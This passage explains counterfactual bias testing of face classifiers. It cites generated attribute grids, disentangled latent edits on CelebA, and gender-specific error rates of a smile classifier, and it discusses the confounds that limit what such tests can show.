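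The test needs many faces, since the classifier may use gender only in some of them. Gender is also too broad to show what needs correcting, so the next step is to undo hair length, facial hair and makeup separately. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated grids of faces that vary several attributes at once, such as hair length and skin tone, and used human annotations to account for any remaining links between attributes. They found that gender classifiers had biases related to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. A conventional comparison of groups of photographs had instead indicated biases related to gender and skin tone.

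For a blond-hair classifier on CelebA, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* moves along several independent latent axes and produces a separate counterfactual for each, instead of changing every relevant attribute at once. These images still need the same checks, because an axis that is independent in the latent space may change more than one visible feature.

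If a generator can't separate two attributes, no edit within its range can separate them either, and some classifiers that treat the attributes differently will give identical scores on all its images. Real photographs can then provide evidence. On CelebA photographs, the smile classifier that Denton and colleagues tested wrongly labelled 16.5% of unsmiling women as smiling, compared with 11.9% of unsmiling men. It missed 5.0% of smiling women and 11.2% of smiling men. The test involved no generator, and we would expect these results from a classifier that treats feminine features as evidence of a smile. But the men and women in the photographs may also differ in pose, lighting or how clearly they smile, so attributing the errors to gender requires comparing faces matched on these features.
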